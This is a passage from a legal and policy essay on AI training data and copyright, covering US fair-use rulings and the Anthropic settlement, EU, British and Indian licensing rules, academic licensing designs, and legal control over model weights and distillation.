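Judge Vince Chhabria, in *Kadrey*, rejected this separation. He thought a court should judge a download in light of its ultimate purpose, which for Meta was training. Under his approach, piracy is still relevant, for instance if the downloading helps keep pirate sites in business, but it is not decisive. He postponed ruling on a claim that Meta had also uploaded pirated books to other people while downloading them.

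Chhabria ruled for Meta but wrote that in many circumstances, training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal. His reason was market dilution, the theory that a model can harm authors by producing enormous numbers of competing works, even if none copies a particular book. He thought machine-written novels could crowd out lesser-known writers but doubted that readers would abandon a famous author for them. He called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren inapt, because teaching a child does not let one person produce countless competing works. The thirteen authors lost largely because they had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution.

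The theory fits the wording of the fourth factor, which concerns the effect of the use on the market for the work. It is harder to reconcile with the usual limits of copyright, which let anyone write another spy novel in a familiar style. Causation is also a problem. If Meta had left out the thirteen plaintiffs' books, Llama would probably have written competing novels almost as well, so those books may have added very little to the harm. The argument is stronger for a large class of authors, because a model trained without any modern fiction might be noticeably worse at writing it.

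Neither ruling binds other judges. The Third Circuit's ruling does bind federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but most major AI companies are being sued in California or New York.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup ruled for Anthropic on training but left it facing a potentially ruinous trial on piracy. In July 2025 he allowed the authors to represent a class of copyright owners. Courts can award $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work, with the highest sums reserved for wilful infringement. The final list contained about 482,460 works, so damages could have ranged from about $362 million to $72 billion.

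Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 a work before legal fees, which is roughly four times the legal minimum and 2 percent of the maximum. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to withdraw any model. The settlement, whose approval Mills dates to July 2026, covered only past conduct and gave Anthropic no licence for future training. The sum is better described as compensation for piracy than, as Mills calls it, a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. Judge Alsup, the only judge to rule on Anthropic's training, had found it lawful, and under his ruling a developer that had bought and scanned the same books would have owed nothing.

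For trade and university press books, the settlement's default was an equal split between author and publisher, about $1,550 each before fees. An author who had kept or recovered all the rights could claim the whole sum. Educational books had no default split, and claimants had to state their shares, usually according to their contracts.

The list was also much shorter than the library of seven million files, because many files were duplicates and only works registered with the Copyright Office in time were eligible. Large American publishers register books routinely, but foreign and self-published authors often don't. The Statute of Anne likewise tied its penalties for new books to registration.

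The settlement also meant that no appeals court reviewed Alsup's distinction between training and piracy. That distinction still affects developers' choices, because buying and scanning a used book costs far less than $3,100.

### Does a missed licence fee count as harm?

Copyright owners often argue that unlicensed training deprives them of licensing fees. Critics answer that this argument is circular because developers will pay for permission only if the law requires it. A judge who counts the lost fees as harm has therefore already assumed that the law requires permission, which is the question the court has to decide.

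Suppose a legal publisher earns $10 million a year from subscriptions and could charge AI developers $2 million to train on its material. If a rival's AI product takes a tenth of the subscribers, the publisher loses $1 million whatever the court decides, but it can collect the $2 million only if it wins. *Ross* was an easier case than most because it involved the loss of subscribers to a rival.

In an earlier dispute, publishers sued the oil company Texaco because its scientists had photocopied journal articles for their own files. In 1994 the appeals court in New York ruled for the publishers, partly because companies could already buy permission through the Copyright Clearance Center, a collecting society. To limit the circularity in this reasoning, the court counted only markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", which became the usual reply to the objection.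 The dissenting judge thought the reasoning was still circular, since the society's licence was worth buying only if photocopying was not fair use.

The reply is strongest when people pay for something they may not have to pay for. Developers have signed many private licensing deals, but these deals don't show what permission alone is worth. A developer may be paying for clean files, a continuous supply of new articles, access to an archive that isn't on the web, or protection from a lawsuit. The first three would still be worth money if training required no permission, but the value of the fourth depends on the legal doubt that the court is supposed to resolve. A judge would need to know what each payment was for before using these deals as evidence.

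Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about much else, but both refused to count lost training fees. Alsup wrote that the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to the market for licensing their works as training data, and Chhabria called the argument for counting the fees circular. Four months earlier, Bibas had counted the potential market for training data. In the Ross appeal, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity told the Third Circuit that this market was already established and that Ross had undermined it. The Writers Guild of America West joined the coalition's brief.

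After receiving more than 10,000 comments on AI and copyright, the Copyright Office concluded in May 2025, in the third part of its report on the subject, that some training would be fair use and some would not. Research that produces no competing works was likely to qualify, but copying vast numbers of works to make commercial content that competes with them, especially after obtaining them illegally, went beyond the established limits of fair use. The office thought lost licence fees should count against the developer where licences are available or likely to become available, but not where licensing is impractical, because there would be no market to harm.

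That approach makes the legal answer depend on how well owners organise. A music industry with a few large catalogues could create a market and strengthen its legal claim, but millions of forum users could not. A rich developer's licensing deals can also become evidence against a poorer one. The office preferred to let private licensing grow and thought it too early for a compulsory licence. It also accepted market dilution as a harm, though it admitted that no court had yet applied the theory in this way.

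The Copyright Office's report on AI training does not bind judges. The office released it as a "pre-publication" version, and the White House dismissed the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, the next day. Some critics suspected a link, but the administration had also just dismissed the Librarian of Congress, who oversaw the office, so the timing is weak evidence of one. Perlmutter challenged her dismissal in court.

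### The New York Times and other plaintiffs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Its complaint included examples of OpenAI's models reproducing long passages of Times articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used unusual prompts to get them. The Times can therefore make an argument that the *Bartz* authors did not, that the model can output copies of its articles to readers. In 2025 Judge Sidney Stein in New York let the newspaper's main copyright claims proceed, and a judicial panel sent similar suits by authors and other news publishers to his court.

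When the Third Circuit ruled in September 2026, no federal appeals court had decided whether training a generative model is fair use. Plaintiffs were still filing new suits. In October, according to Mills, Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic and included a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law that bans breaking digital locks. Such a claim could matter a good deal if it succeeds, because fair use is not clearly a defence to breaking a lock.

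The plaintiffs in the book cases were individual authors, but intermediaries have led most of the litigation over news, music and legal publishing. Thomson Reuters owns the headnotes its editors write, and the Times owns most of what its staff write. Companies took both sides. In the *Ross* appeal, some of Westlaw's newer competitors filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025) in support of Ross. Ross still had outside support after it closed, but unlike Donaldson it no longer had a business to protect.

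The prediction that trained models will stay in use has held in these cases. Anthropic kept its models, Meta won, and Ross closed its service without a court order. The prediction that intermediaries will get at least half the money is much less certain. Publishers get exactly half under the *Bartz* settlement's default, but authors who control all their rights get the full payment, so authors as a group could get more than half.

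*Ross* only indirectly supports the prediction that newcomers will get worse terms than frontier developers. Thomson Reuters refused to license its material to a start-up that wanted to compete with it, which is the first of the two strategies Wu described. It might also have refused a large company with the same plan. The cases don't yet show whether Congress will ratify a bargain, but they give each side a reason to hold out. Developers can point to two rulings that training is fair use, and copyright owners to an appeals court victory and a judge who told future plaintiffs what evidence to bring.

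## AI training data in legislation and licensing schemes

While American judges apply fair use one case at a time, the European Union has a written rule. Its 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining, which means using software to find patterns in large amounts of text or data. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. Universities and other research bodies may mine works for scientific research even if the owner objects.

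The European Commission's 2016 draft of the text and data mining exception covered only research bodies. Libraries, start-ups and software companies wanted it to cover everyone, while publishers wanted data miners to buy licences. As a compromise, lawmakers let copyright owners opt out. The negotiations did not concern chatbots, but lawmakers defined mining broadly, and AI developers now rely on that definition, much as YouTube relied on the wording of the American copyright safe harbour, which was written before the company existed.

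Copyright owners receive no payment under the EU's opt-out rule, but those who reserve their rights can try to sell licences. Under the AI Act of 2024, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must have a policy for respecting these reservations and must publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 got two more years to comply, a mild form of grandfathering.

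Many websites reserve their rights in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) should leave alone. The file applies to a whole website, not to individual works, so a photographer can't use it to protect copies of her pictures on other people's sites. Creative Commons, the non-profit that writes standard free licences, complains in *Key Issues* (2026) that there is no agreed standard for opting out and that existing tools are not respected. It wants an EU register of opt-outs and a levy to support open information in general, without giving individual owners a right to payment.

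Technology companies are also lobbying over the details. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief paid for by Meta, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out against any system requiring a licence for every item, and asks for standard, machine-readable reservations. Biga acknowledges a trade-off, since easier access for developers means less money for owners. In *Copyright & AI*, published by a technology industry project, Wham (2026) warns the Commission against imposing opt-out tools that don't work.

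The rule may change. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted for what Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026) calls a permanent fix, though only the Commission can propose a law. In September the Commission asked for views on copyright and AI by 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). One part of its *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment* covers licensing and enforcement.

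### Like Company v. Google

On the day the consultation closed, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice gave his opinion in what Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) describes as the first generative AI and copyright case to reach that court. Like Company publishes free local news about Lake Balaton in Hungary, funded by advertising. In 2023 it reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. Someone later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarise the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, details that were not in the article.

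Like Company sued under the press publishers' right rather than copyright. The 2019 directive created this separate right after a long campaign by the newspaper industry. Like the EU database right, it was made for one industry. It gives publishers control for two years over how internet companies use their articles, and requires publishers to give journalists an "appropriate share" of the income.

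*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Szpunar answers them anyway, but warns that some of his views are provisional. He says that training involves copying, but that the text and data mining exception generally permits it unless the owner has opted out.

Szpunar is stricter about chatbots that fetch an article to answer a question. Rijo explains that a chatbot can infringe the press right if it gets around a paywall or a block on bots, or if its answer follows the article's way of telling the story so closely that readers no longer need the original. Szpunar rejects Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free have implicitly agreed to this. But anyone may repeat the facts, and Like Company's own example probably does not meet his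 test for infringement.

The EU court's judges have yet to rule, and they don't have to follow its adviser. A ruling against Google could force it to pay publishers, according to Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026). A group of copyright scholars is wary of that result. Their *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could leave Europe renting AI from foreign multinationals without settling whether creators consent or how they share the revenue.

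Szpunar's approach would give publishers more bargaining power over current news than over their archives. A developer would owe nothing for an old article it trained on before the publisher opted out, but it would still need new articles as they are published for its chatbot to cover current news.

### Britain drops its opt-out

In December 2024 the British government proposed a copyright exception much like Europe's as its preferred option. Paul McCartney and Elton John campaigned against it, and more than a thousand musicians released a silent album in protest. The House of Lords repeatedly amended a data bill to make AI developers disclose what they had trained on, but the Commons kept removing the amendments. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026) describes the compromise, in which the government promised an economic assessment and a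 report by 18 March 2026.

Only 3 percent of respondents to the government's consultation supported the opt-out, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). That figure reflects how well the creative side organised more than it reflects public opinion. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 11,520 responses, most of them from the creative side, and notes that many repeated or built on template letters. The templates made it easy for thousands of scattered artists to take part, when Olson would have expected them to stay silent. Some AI companies also disliked the opt-out, because other countries' rules were looser, so the government's compromise drew objections from both sides.

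In its March report the government dropped its preference without choosing another option, and said it would not intervene in the licensing market for now. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) concludes that copying works in Britain for commercial AI training still requires a licence. Copyright owners therefore won, but their victory is limited because developers can train elsewhere. Getty Images had to drop its training claim against Stability AI, which makes image generators, because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain.

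The British government has since said little more. In August it answered Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* by promising not to change the law unless it was confident the changes would work. In October the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to ask which minister was now responsible and what the government was doing for collective licensing (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). Australia is considering the kind of opt-out that Britain abandoned, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

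### India's single licence

In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed letting AI developers train on any work they could lawfully access, provided they paid a royalty. Copyright owners would not be able to refuse. A single non-profit body made up of copyright owners' organisations would collect the royalties and pass them to those organisations to distribute. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, which could be a share of each developer's revenue. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and asked for a copyright exception that owners could opt out of.

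The plan resembles the American music licence of 1909, but dividing the money would be harder. Manufacturers could count piano rolls, whereas nobody can measure how much one novel contributed to a model, so the Indian organisations would need a formula. They could pay by the number of works, by their length or by past sales, and each choice would favour different members. Writing the formula would therefore give the organisations considerable power, even though the government would set the total.

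A court ruling then changed the bargaining. The news agency ANI had sued OpenAI and asked the Delhi High Court for an interim injunction. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reports that Justice Amit Bansal refused in July 2026. The judge found that OpenAI's training was provisionally lawful under India's fair dealing rules, and that nobody could afford to develop a language model if doing so "would require licenses from multiple sources".

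That remark doesn't count against the committee's plan, which would need only one licence. But the ruling weakens the committee's bargaining position. If developers owe nothing under existing law, they have little reason to accept a royalty and can hold out, as the American cable operators did. The committee had promised a second paper by February, but in October, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the committee still hadn't prepared one.

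| | EU exception | Britain's present law | India's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts with the right | Developers, until the owner objects | Owners | Developers, who must pay owners |
| What it covers | Copying works to analyse them | Copying in Britain for commercial training | Training on works the developer can lawfully access |
| How long it lasts | As long as the copyright | As long as the copyright | As long as the copyright |
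| Main exception | Research bodies can ignore an opt-out | Non-commercial research | None for owners who want to refuse |
| Who runs it | Owners post reservations, and the Commission checks developers' policies | Courts | A central body collects, and a government committee sets the rate |
| Who gets paid | Owners who opt out and find a buyer | Owners who find a buyer | Owners' organisations, then their members |

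### Washington waits for the courts

In March 2026 the White House published its recommendations to Congress on AI. The White House said it considered training on copyrighted works lawful but wanted to leave the question to the courts. It also suggested that Congress let copyright owners bargain with developers as a group without breaking antitrust law, as long as Congress did not decide when a developer needs a licence.

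Members of Congress have introduced more forceful bills. One, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let people sue companies that train on their work without consent. Another, the TRAIN Act, would help copyright owners find out whether a developer had used their work. Neither is a deal that both industries have endorsed, so the prediction about Congress remains untested. An antitrust exemption would be a smaller step, but it would help whichever organisations do the bargaining.

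### What the private deals pay

Large companies have made their own licensing deals without waiting for a statute. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Amazon reportedly agreed in 2025 to pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Google's deal with the discussion site Reddit was reportedly worth about $60 million a year, but it gave no share to the users who wrote nearly all of the site's posts.

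Book publishers have to involve authors more often, because many author contracts don't mention AI. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its non-fiction authors a three-year deal with Microsoft at $5,000 a title, which author and publisher would split equally. The *Bartz* settlement has the same default split for trade books. In music, Universal and Warner settled lawsuits against the song generator Udio in late 2025 and agreed to launch licensed services with it, but did not publish the terms.

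Secrecy around licensing deals makes it hard to tell whether newcomers pay more than frontier developers. The British government says there is too little public information about the deals to assess their effects. It also heard concerns that large organisations would benefit more than individuals and small firms.

Collective licences could help smaller copyright owners. Stim, the Swedish music collecting society, introduced one for AI companies in 2025. GEMA, Stim's German counterpart, sued OpenAI, and in November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics. The court held that the exception for text and data mining did not cover this memorisation, so the exception's value to developers could depend heavily on what a model retains.

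### Charging the crawlers

A website can also set its own terms. Really Simple Licensing, a format that Reddit, Yahoo and others backed in 2025, lets a site use its robots.txt file to ask for credit, a subscription, a fee for each page a crawler takes, or a fee each time an AI system uses the page in an answer. The file does not block crawlers that ignore these terms. A related non-profit, modelled on the music society ASCAP, offers to negotiate for its members.

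Cloudflare, whose network carries the traffic of about a fifth of all websites, can block many AI crawlers. In July 2025 it began blocking them by default on new customers' sites and testing a payment system. The site's owner sets a price, and if the crawler's operator won't pay, the crawler gets an error message instead of the page. Cloudflare bills the operator and passes the money on to the owner. If the Court of Justice follows Szpunar, these blocks will also carry more legal weight, because a chatbot that gets around one can infringe the press right.

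Cloudflare would then be doing several of the Stationers' Company's old jobs. It can identify crawlers, record what they take and refuse those that don't pay. It has less power than the Company did, because it doesn't own the works and its customers can move to a competing network. It could still mistake a small search engine's or an archive's crawler for a fake and shut it out. Creative Commons wants any system for identifying crawlers to protect privacy and public-interest uses.

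Publishers find it harder to charge Google for their content than to charge a company that runs only a chatbot, because they depend on Google's search engine for readers. When the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025, publishers complained that they could not refuse to appear in Google's AI answers without risking their place in its search results. Network companies could therefore come to control most developers' access to publishers' content, while Google keeps its power over publishers.

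Neither arrangement much helps someone who writes for another person's website. Whoever runs the site receives the payment, and the writer's share depends on her contract. A site that copies an original report could also collect the same crawler fee as the site that first published it, for less work.

### Two academic designs

In *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need ‘Learnright.’*, Malone and Pasquale (2026) propose giving copyright owners a new exclusive right over AI learning. Developers would have to buy a licence before training, at a market price. A society like ASCAP could sell the licences, or creators could choose among specialist brokers such as TollBit and ProRata.AI. Auditors would inspect training data, and employees who reported violations would be rewarded. Creators would have to opt in, so developers would not need to trace the owner of every forgotten web page.

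Malone and Pasquale say the government would not need to set prices under this scheme. But a court ended up settling disputes over ASCAP's fees, and the same would probably happen to a clearing house that sold most of the world's training rights. Competing brokers might avoid that, but a developer would then have to deal with all of them.

Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, raise a different objection to strong rights. They model a market in which bargaining costs nothing and every creator owns her work. Each work is an imperfect estimate of the best answer to a question, and creators can make it more accurate at increasing cost. A single developer offers a price per unit of accuracy and combines the works. If the developer can take everything for free, nobody in the model creates anything. But even with full property rights, the combined accuracy is only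 half the level that would be best for society.

To see where the loss comes from, suppose two creators can each produce *k* units of accuracy at a cost of *k*²/2 dollars, and each unit of combined accuracy is worth $1 to the developer.

| | Errors unrelated | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best output from each creator | 1 unit | 0.67 units |
| Price the developer offers | $0.50 | $0.33 |
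| Output at that price | 0.5 units | 0.33 units |

Farboodi and colleagues emphasise the correlation between works. When two works overlap, each creator who sells hers also gives away part of what the other has to sell, so the price falls. But in this example output is half the best level even when the works don't overlap, because the developer is the only buyer and holds down the price. A competing developer might therefore help creators as much as a stronger right would.

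The model also predicts an originality penalty. Ideally, creators who depart from conventional opinion would put in much more effort than others, so when creators are underpaid, society loses more work from these creators than from others. The model does not yet include sales to readers, which Farboodi and colleagues plan to add. A novelist who lives on bookshop sales will not stop writing because an AI developer pays her nothing, but she might if its products took her readers.

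As a remedy, Farboodi and colleagues propose a regulated data intermediary that bargains for many creators at once. It would charge developers a high fixed fee for access but little for each additional work. It would also take a small share of creators' usage income to fund a bonus for original work. To calculate the bonus, the intermediary would need to know how original each work was and what it had cost to make. They assume it knows this, but admit that a real one would not. They also worry that if creators ran the intermediary by majority vote, the majority, who make conventional work, would abolish the bonus.

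The fixed fee would also burden small developers more than large ones. A $10 million charge would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer earning $10 billion a year, but all the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million. RCA's minimum royalty put small radio makers at a similar disadvantage in 1927. A fee that rose with revenue would avoid this problem, but it would also charge developers for improvements unrelated to the training data.

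### Should the licence be compulsory?

The best argument for a compulsory licence is that it would give every developer the same access. A start-up can't negotiate with thousands of publishers, and it can't match what OpenAI paid News Corp. In 1909 a fixed price stopped Aeolian from using private contracts to control popular music, and it could stop a developer from doing the same with training data. A compulsory licence would also pay owners whose works, such as most blog posts, are worth too little as training data to justify a negotiation.

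Payments for training data might be too small to matter. Models train on billions of works, and a fund of $1 billion a year divided equally among 5 billion of them would pay 20 cents a year for each. Finding a work's owner would usually cost more than that, so the money would tend to go to the owners of large catalogues, who already have staff and records, or stay with the societies that collect it.

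The case for letting owners refuse is also stronger than it was in 1909. A composer who lost control over recordings still sold songs, and other companies' piano rolls could make those songs more popular. A developer that trains on an illustrator's pictures may sell a service that replaces illustrators. A royalty based on the value of one more picture in the training data would fall far short of that loss, and a tribunal would have no market price to correct it with, because a compulsory licence removes the market. A bad rate can also last for decades, as the two-cent music royalty did.

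These objections are strongest for large catalogues and weakest for the scattered text of the open web. A single negotiation with Universal covers millions of songs, so the law has little reason to take away Universal's right to refuse. For ordinary web pages, the realistic alternative to a fixed royalty is usually no payment. A legislature could let owners opt out and set a royalty for those who don't. But the owners of the most valuable catalogues would then opt out and sell to the developers with the most money, and a start-up would get equal access only to the rest.

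## Who controls model weights and what can be learned from their outputs

A model's weights can fit on a few hard drives, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A rival without the weights can still train its own model on the first model's answers, a method called distillation. Developers therefore want to control both the weights and the answers. The law protects the weights fairly well while they stay secret, but it gives developers much less control over the answers.

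### Why existing law fits weights badly

American copyright requires a human author, and a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 that a machine cannot be one. Engineers choose the training data and design the model, but an automatic procedure sets the weights. A developer could still claim authorship by analogy to a photographer, who owns her picture even though the camera records it. But copyright also excludes systems and methods of operation. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe 2026) traces that rule to *Baker v. Selden*, in which the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system did not cover the system. Weights are valuable for what they make a computer do, and nobody reads them for their expression. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley 2025) finds it far from clear what legal rights a developer has in them.

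Patents don't suit weights much better. A developer can patent a new training method but must disclose how the method works, and applications often take about two years, by which time a leading model may be out of date. McCabe adds that a model improves through many small changes, so there may be no single inventive step to patent. Europe's database right probably doesn't help either. It covers collections of independent items that a user can retrieve one by one, and a single weight means nothing without the others.

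Trade secret law fits model weights best, as long as the developer takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. But it allows a rival to train a similar model independently, and a leak ends the protection. In 2023 the weights of Meta's first Llama model appeared online about a week after the company began sharing them with selected researchers. Meta could object to particular copies but could not make the weights secret again.

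A developer that sells answers to millions of people can hardly call each answer a secret, but one American case suggests that a very large collection of answers might be protected. Compulife let people look up life-insurance quotes online, and a competitor used a program to collect millions of them. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that taking so many could amount to stealing the secret database behind them, even though anyone could see a single quote. Developers could cite that ruling, but the comparison is imperfect because enough quotes reproduce the database, whereas a distilled model has different weights from the original.

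### Do weights contain other people's works?

Developers may have no copyright in their weights, but other people might. If weights contain copies of the works used in training, the owners of those works could object whenever someone copies or distributes the weights, even if the training took place abroad. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart and reached different conclusions about whether weights contain such copies.

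Getty Images had dropped its claim that Stability AI infringed copyright by training in Britain, but it kept a claim about imports. British law forbids importing an article that the importer has reason to believe is an infringing copy. Getty argued that the weights of Stability's image generator, Stable Diffusion, were such an article. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an electronic file could be an article. But she held that copying photographs during training did not make the weights an infringing copy, because the weights neither stored nor reproduced Getty's photographs. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

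In the Munich case, GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. The court concluded that the lyrics were in the weights, and that this counted as copying even though the text was spread across many numbers and existed only as probabilities. The judgment was open to appeal.

The evidence explains much of the difference. GEMA could point to lyrics that the model reproduced nearly intact, while Getty's argument about imports did not depend on the model having memorised particular photographs. A model can contain copies of a few works and nothing recognisable of the rest. If other courts take that view, the owners of famous works will benefit most, because those works appear most often in training data.

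The Munich reasoning could be expensive for developers. Blocking a song from a chatbot's answers would leave the copy in the model's weights, and a developer can't delete a song from a trained model the way it would delete a file. A final order against such a copy might force the developer to buy a licence, retrain the model or withdraw it, which would test the prediction that trained models will stay in use.

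### How contracts fill the gap

Developers also control weights and outputs through their terms of service. McCabe argues that five kinds of clause together give an AI vendor much of what ownership would. His example is a bank that uses a vendor's fraud-detection system and improves it by supplying transaction data, examples of fraud and corrections.

| Clause | What the vendor's contract provides | What it means for the bank |
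|---|---|---|
| Service framing | The bank buys access to a service | It gets no share in the model it helps to improve |
| Narrow outputs | The bank owns only the results the system returns | Changes to the weights are not included |
| Residual rights | The vendor keeps every right it does not expressly grant | The vendor keeps the weights without mentioning them |
| Improvement clause | All improvements belong to the vendor, whoever contributed | The bank's corrections earn it nothing |
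| Use restrictions | The bank may not reverse-engineer the system or train a competing one on its results | It cannot use the results to build a replacement |

None of these clauses requires a court to decide whether anyone can own weights. After the contract ends, the vendor can sell the improved system to the bank's competitors, while the bank has to start again with another supplier. McCabe finds that even large customers, who can bargain over price and liability, rarely change these terms.

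McCabe argues that even a bank with lawyers doesn't know what it is giving up when it agrees to such a clause, because it can't see how much its data improved the model. He wants judges to examine these clauses more closely before enforcing them, but not to strike them all down. His concern fits specialised systems like the bank's better than general chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic promise business customers that they won't train on their data by default, which suggests that customers can get this protection when they notice the issue. The ban on training competing models is a more serious restriction for users of general models.

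Henderson and Lemley doubt that a court would enforce that ban. When they wrote in 2025, developers had suspended accounts for breaking their terms, but none had sought damages or a court order. Developers probably own neither the weights nor the answers, so they may have nothing to license. Several developers assign users whatever rights exist in the answers while forbidding them to use the answers to compete.

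Under a doctrine called preemption, American copyright law can also override a contract that recreates a right Congress chose not to grant. Courts disagree about how far the doctrine goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, an appeals court enforced a licence that restricted the use of telephone listings, although *Feist* had left such facts free to copy. The court reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who agree to it. Another appeals court had earlier refused to enforce a contractual ban on taking software apart. In 2022 a third rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Like Genius, which did not own the lyrics, AI developers probably don't own their models' answers.

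Henderson and Lemley see good reasons not to enforce many of these terms, which can discourage honest research and restrict competition. They accept that developers would then lose a tool against harmful uses, but they would rather have legislatures decide which uses to forbid.

McCabe may still be right about the practical effect of the terms, because a developer can close a customer's account without going to court. A bank that depends on the service will probably obey even a doubtful clause. But contracts are weakest against the companies that developers complain about most. A foreign company using false accounts has much less to fear, and someone who finds a model's answers on a public website never agreed to any terms.

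### From terms of service to federal law

Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about using it on another company's model without permission. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each complained, publicly or to lawmakers, about attempts to copy their models' abilities. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000, less than 1 percent, to DeepSeek.

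The government responded within weeks. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, by 43 votes to 0. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memorandum, NSTM-4. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share information with developers, work with them on defences and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible, but the memorandum imposed no penalties.

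H.R. 8283 would go further by requiring the government to identify foreign organisations that carry out "model extraction attacks" and publish their names. Officials would then decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. The president could also freeze their assets in the United States.

| | Trade secrets | Terms of service | H.R. 8283 |
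|---|---|---|---|
| First owner | Whoever keeps valuable information secret | Nobody, but the developer sets the conditions | American companies that control access to a closed model |
| What it covers | Theft and breach of confidence | Uses the terms forbid | Unauthorised extraction of a model's abilities to build or improve another |
| Length | Until the secret is out | As long as the terms apply | No fixed term |
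| Main exceptions | Independent discovery and lawful reverse engineering | People who never agreed to the terms | American offenders, open models and training the owner permits |
| Who runs it | Courts | The developer, then courts | Federal agencies and the president |

The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* matter more than the penalties. Under the bill as introduced, unauthorised extraction counts as an attack if it gets around access controls, uses false credentials or breaks a term that specifically forbids training on the outputs. A foreign company that opened an account under its own name could therefore commit an attack by breaking a contract term that an American judge might refuse to enforce.

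The bill also treats a company as a model's owner if it has enough intellectual property or contractual rights to restrict access, so a developer would not need to prove that anyone can own weights. But the developer would not gain a right to sue, and the bill would not contradict the prediction that nobody will get a special property right in weights. The definition depends on querying the model, so it does not seem to cover a company that trains on answers other people have posted online.

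Although the bill is aimed at China and Russia, it could apply to any foreign company that carries out an attack, including one in France or Canada. It would not cover an American start-up that did the same thing. It also excludes models whose developers publish the weights, so it would protect companies that keep their models closed.

The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that running the bill's scheme would take the equivalent of five full-time employees and cost $35 million through 2031. It expects very few additional people and organisations to face penalties.

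In June the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, tried to add it to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The House passed its defence bill in July, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). That bill apparently did not include the model-theft provisions, since the Huizenga amendment in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* concerns missile technology. H.R. 8283 had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged the government to pass it.

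A milder proposal followed in October, the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary guidance on distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models. This would give a technical agency a chance to decide what counts as an attack, which H.R. 8283 largely leaves to developers' contracts.

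### The security case

Supporters of a federal rule argue that developers can't solve the problem alone. Developers can close accounts and improve their defences, but a foreign company risks little by trying again. Just Security argues that only the government can make these campaigns not worth attempting. It also warns that abilities taken from American models could reach China's military and intelligence services through the country's policy of sharing civilian technology with the armed forces. A distilled model may also lack the original's safeguards, so it could be more dangerous as well as cheaper.

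FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies on national security, adds that distillation lets China get around American limits on chip exports. A Chinese developer that can learn from an American model needs less computing power to reach a given level of capability. Representative George Whitesides, a sponsor of the October bill, argues that each month of delay gives the United States another month to build safeguards.

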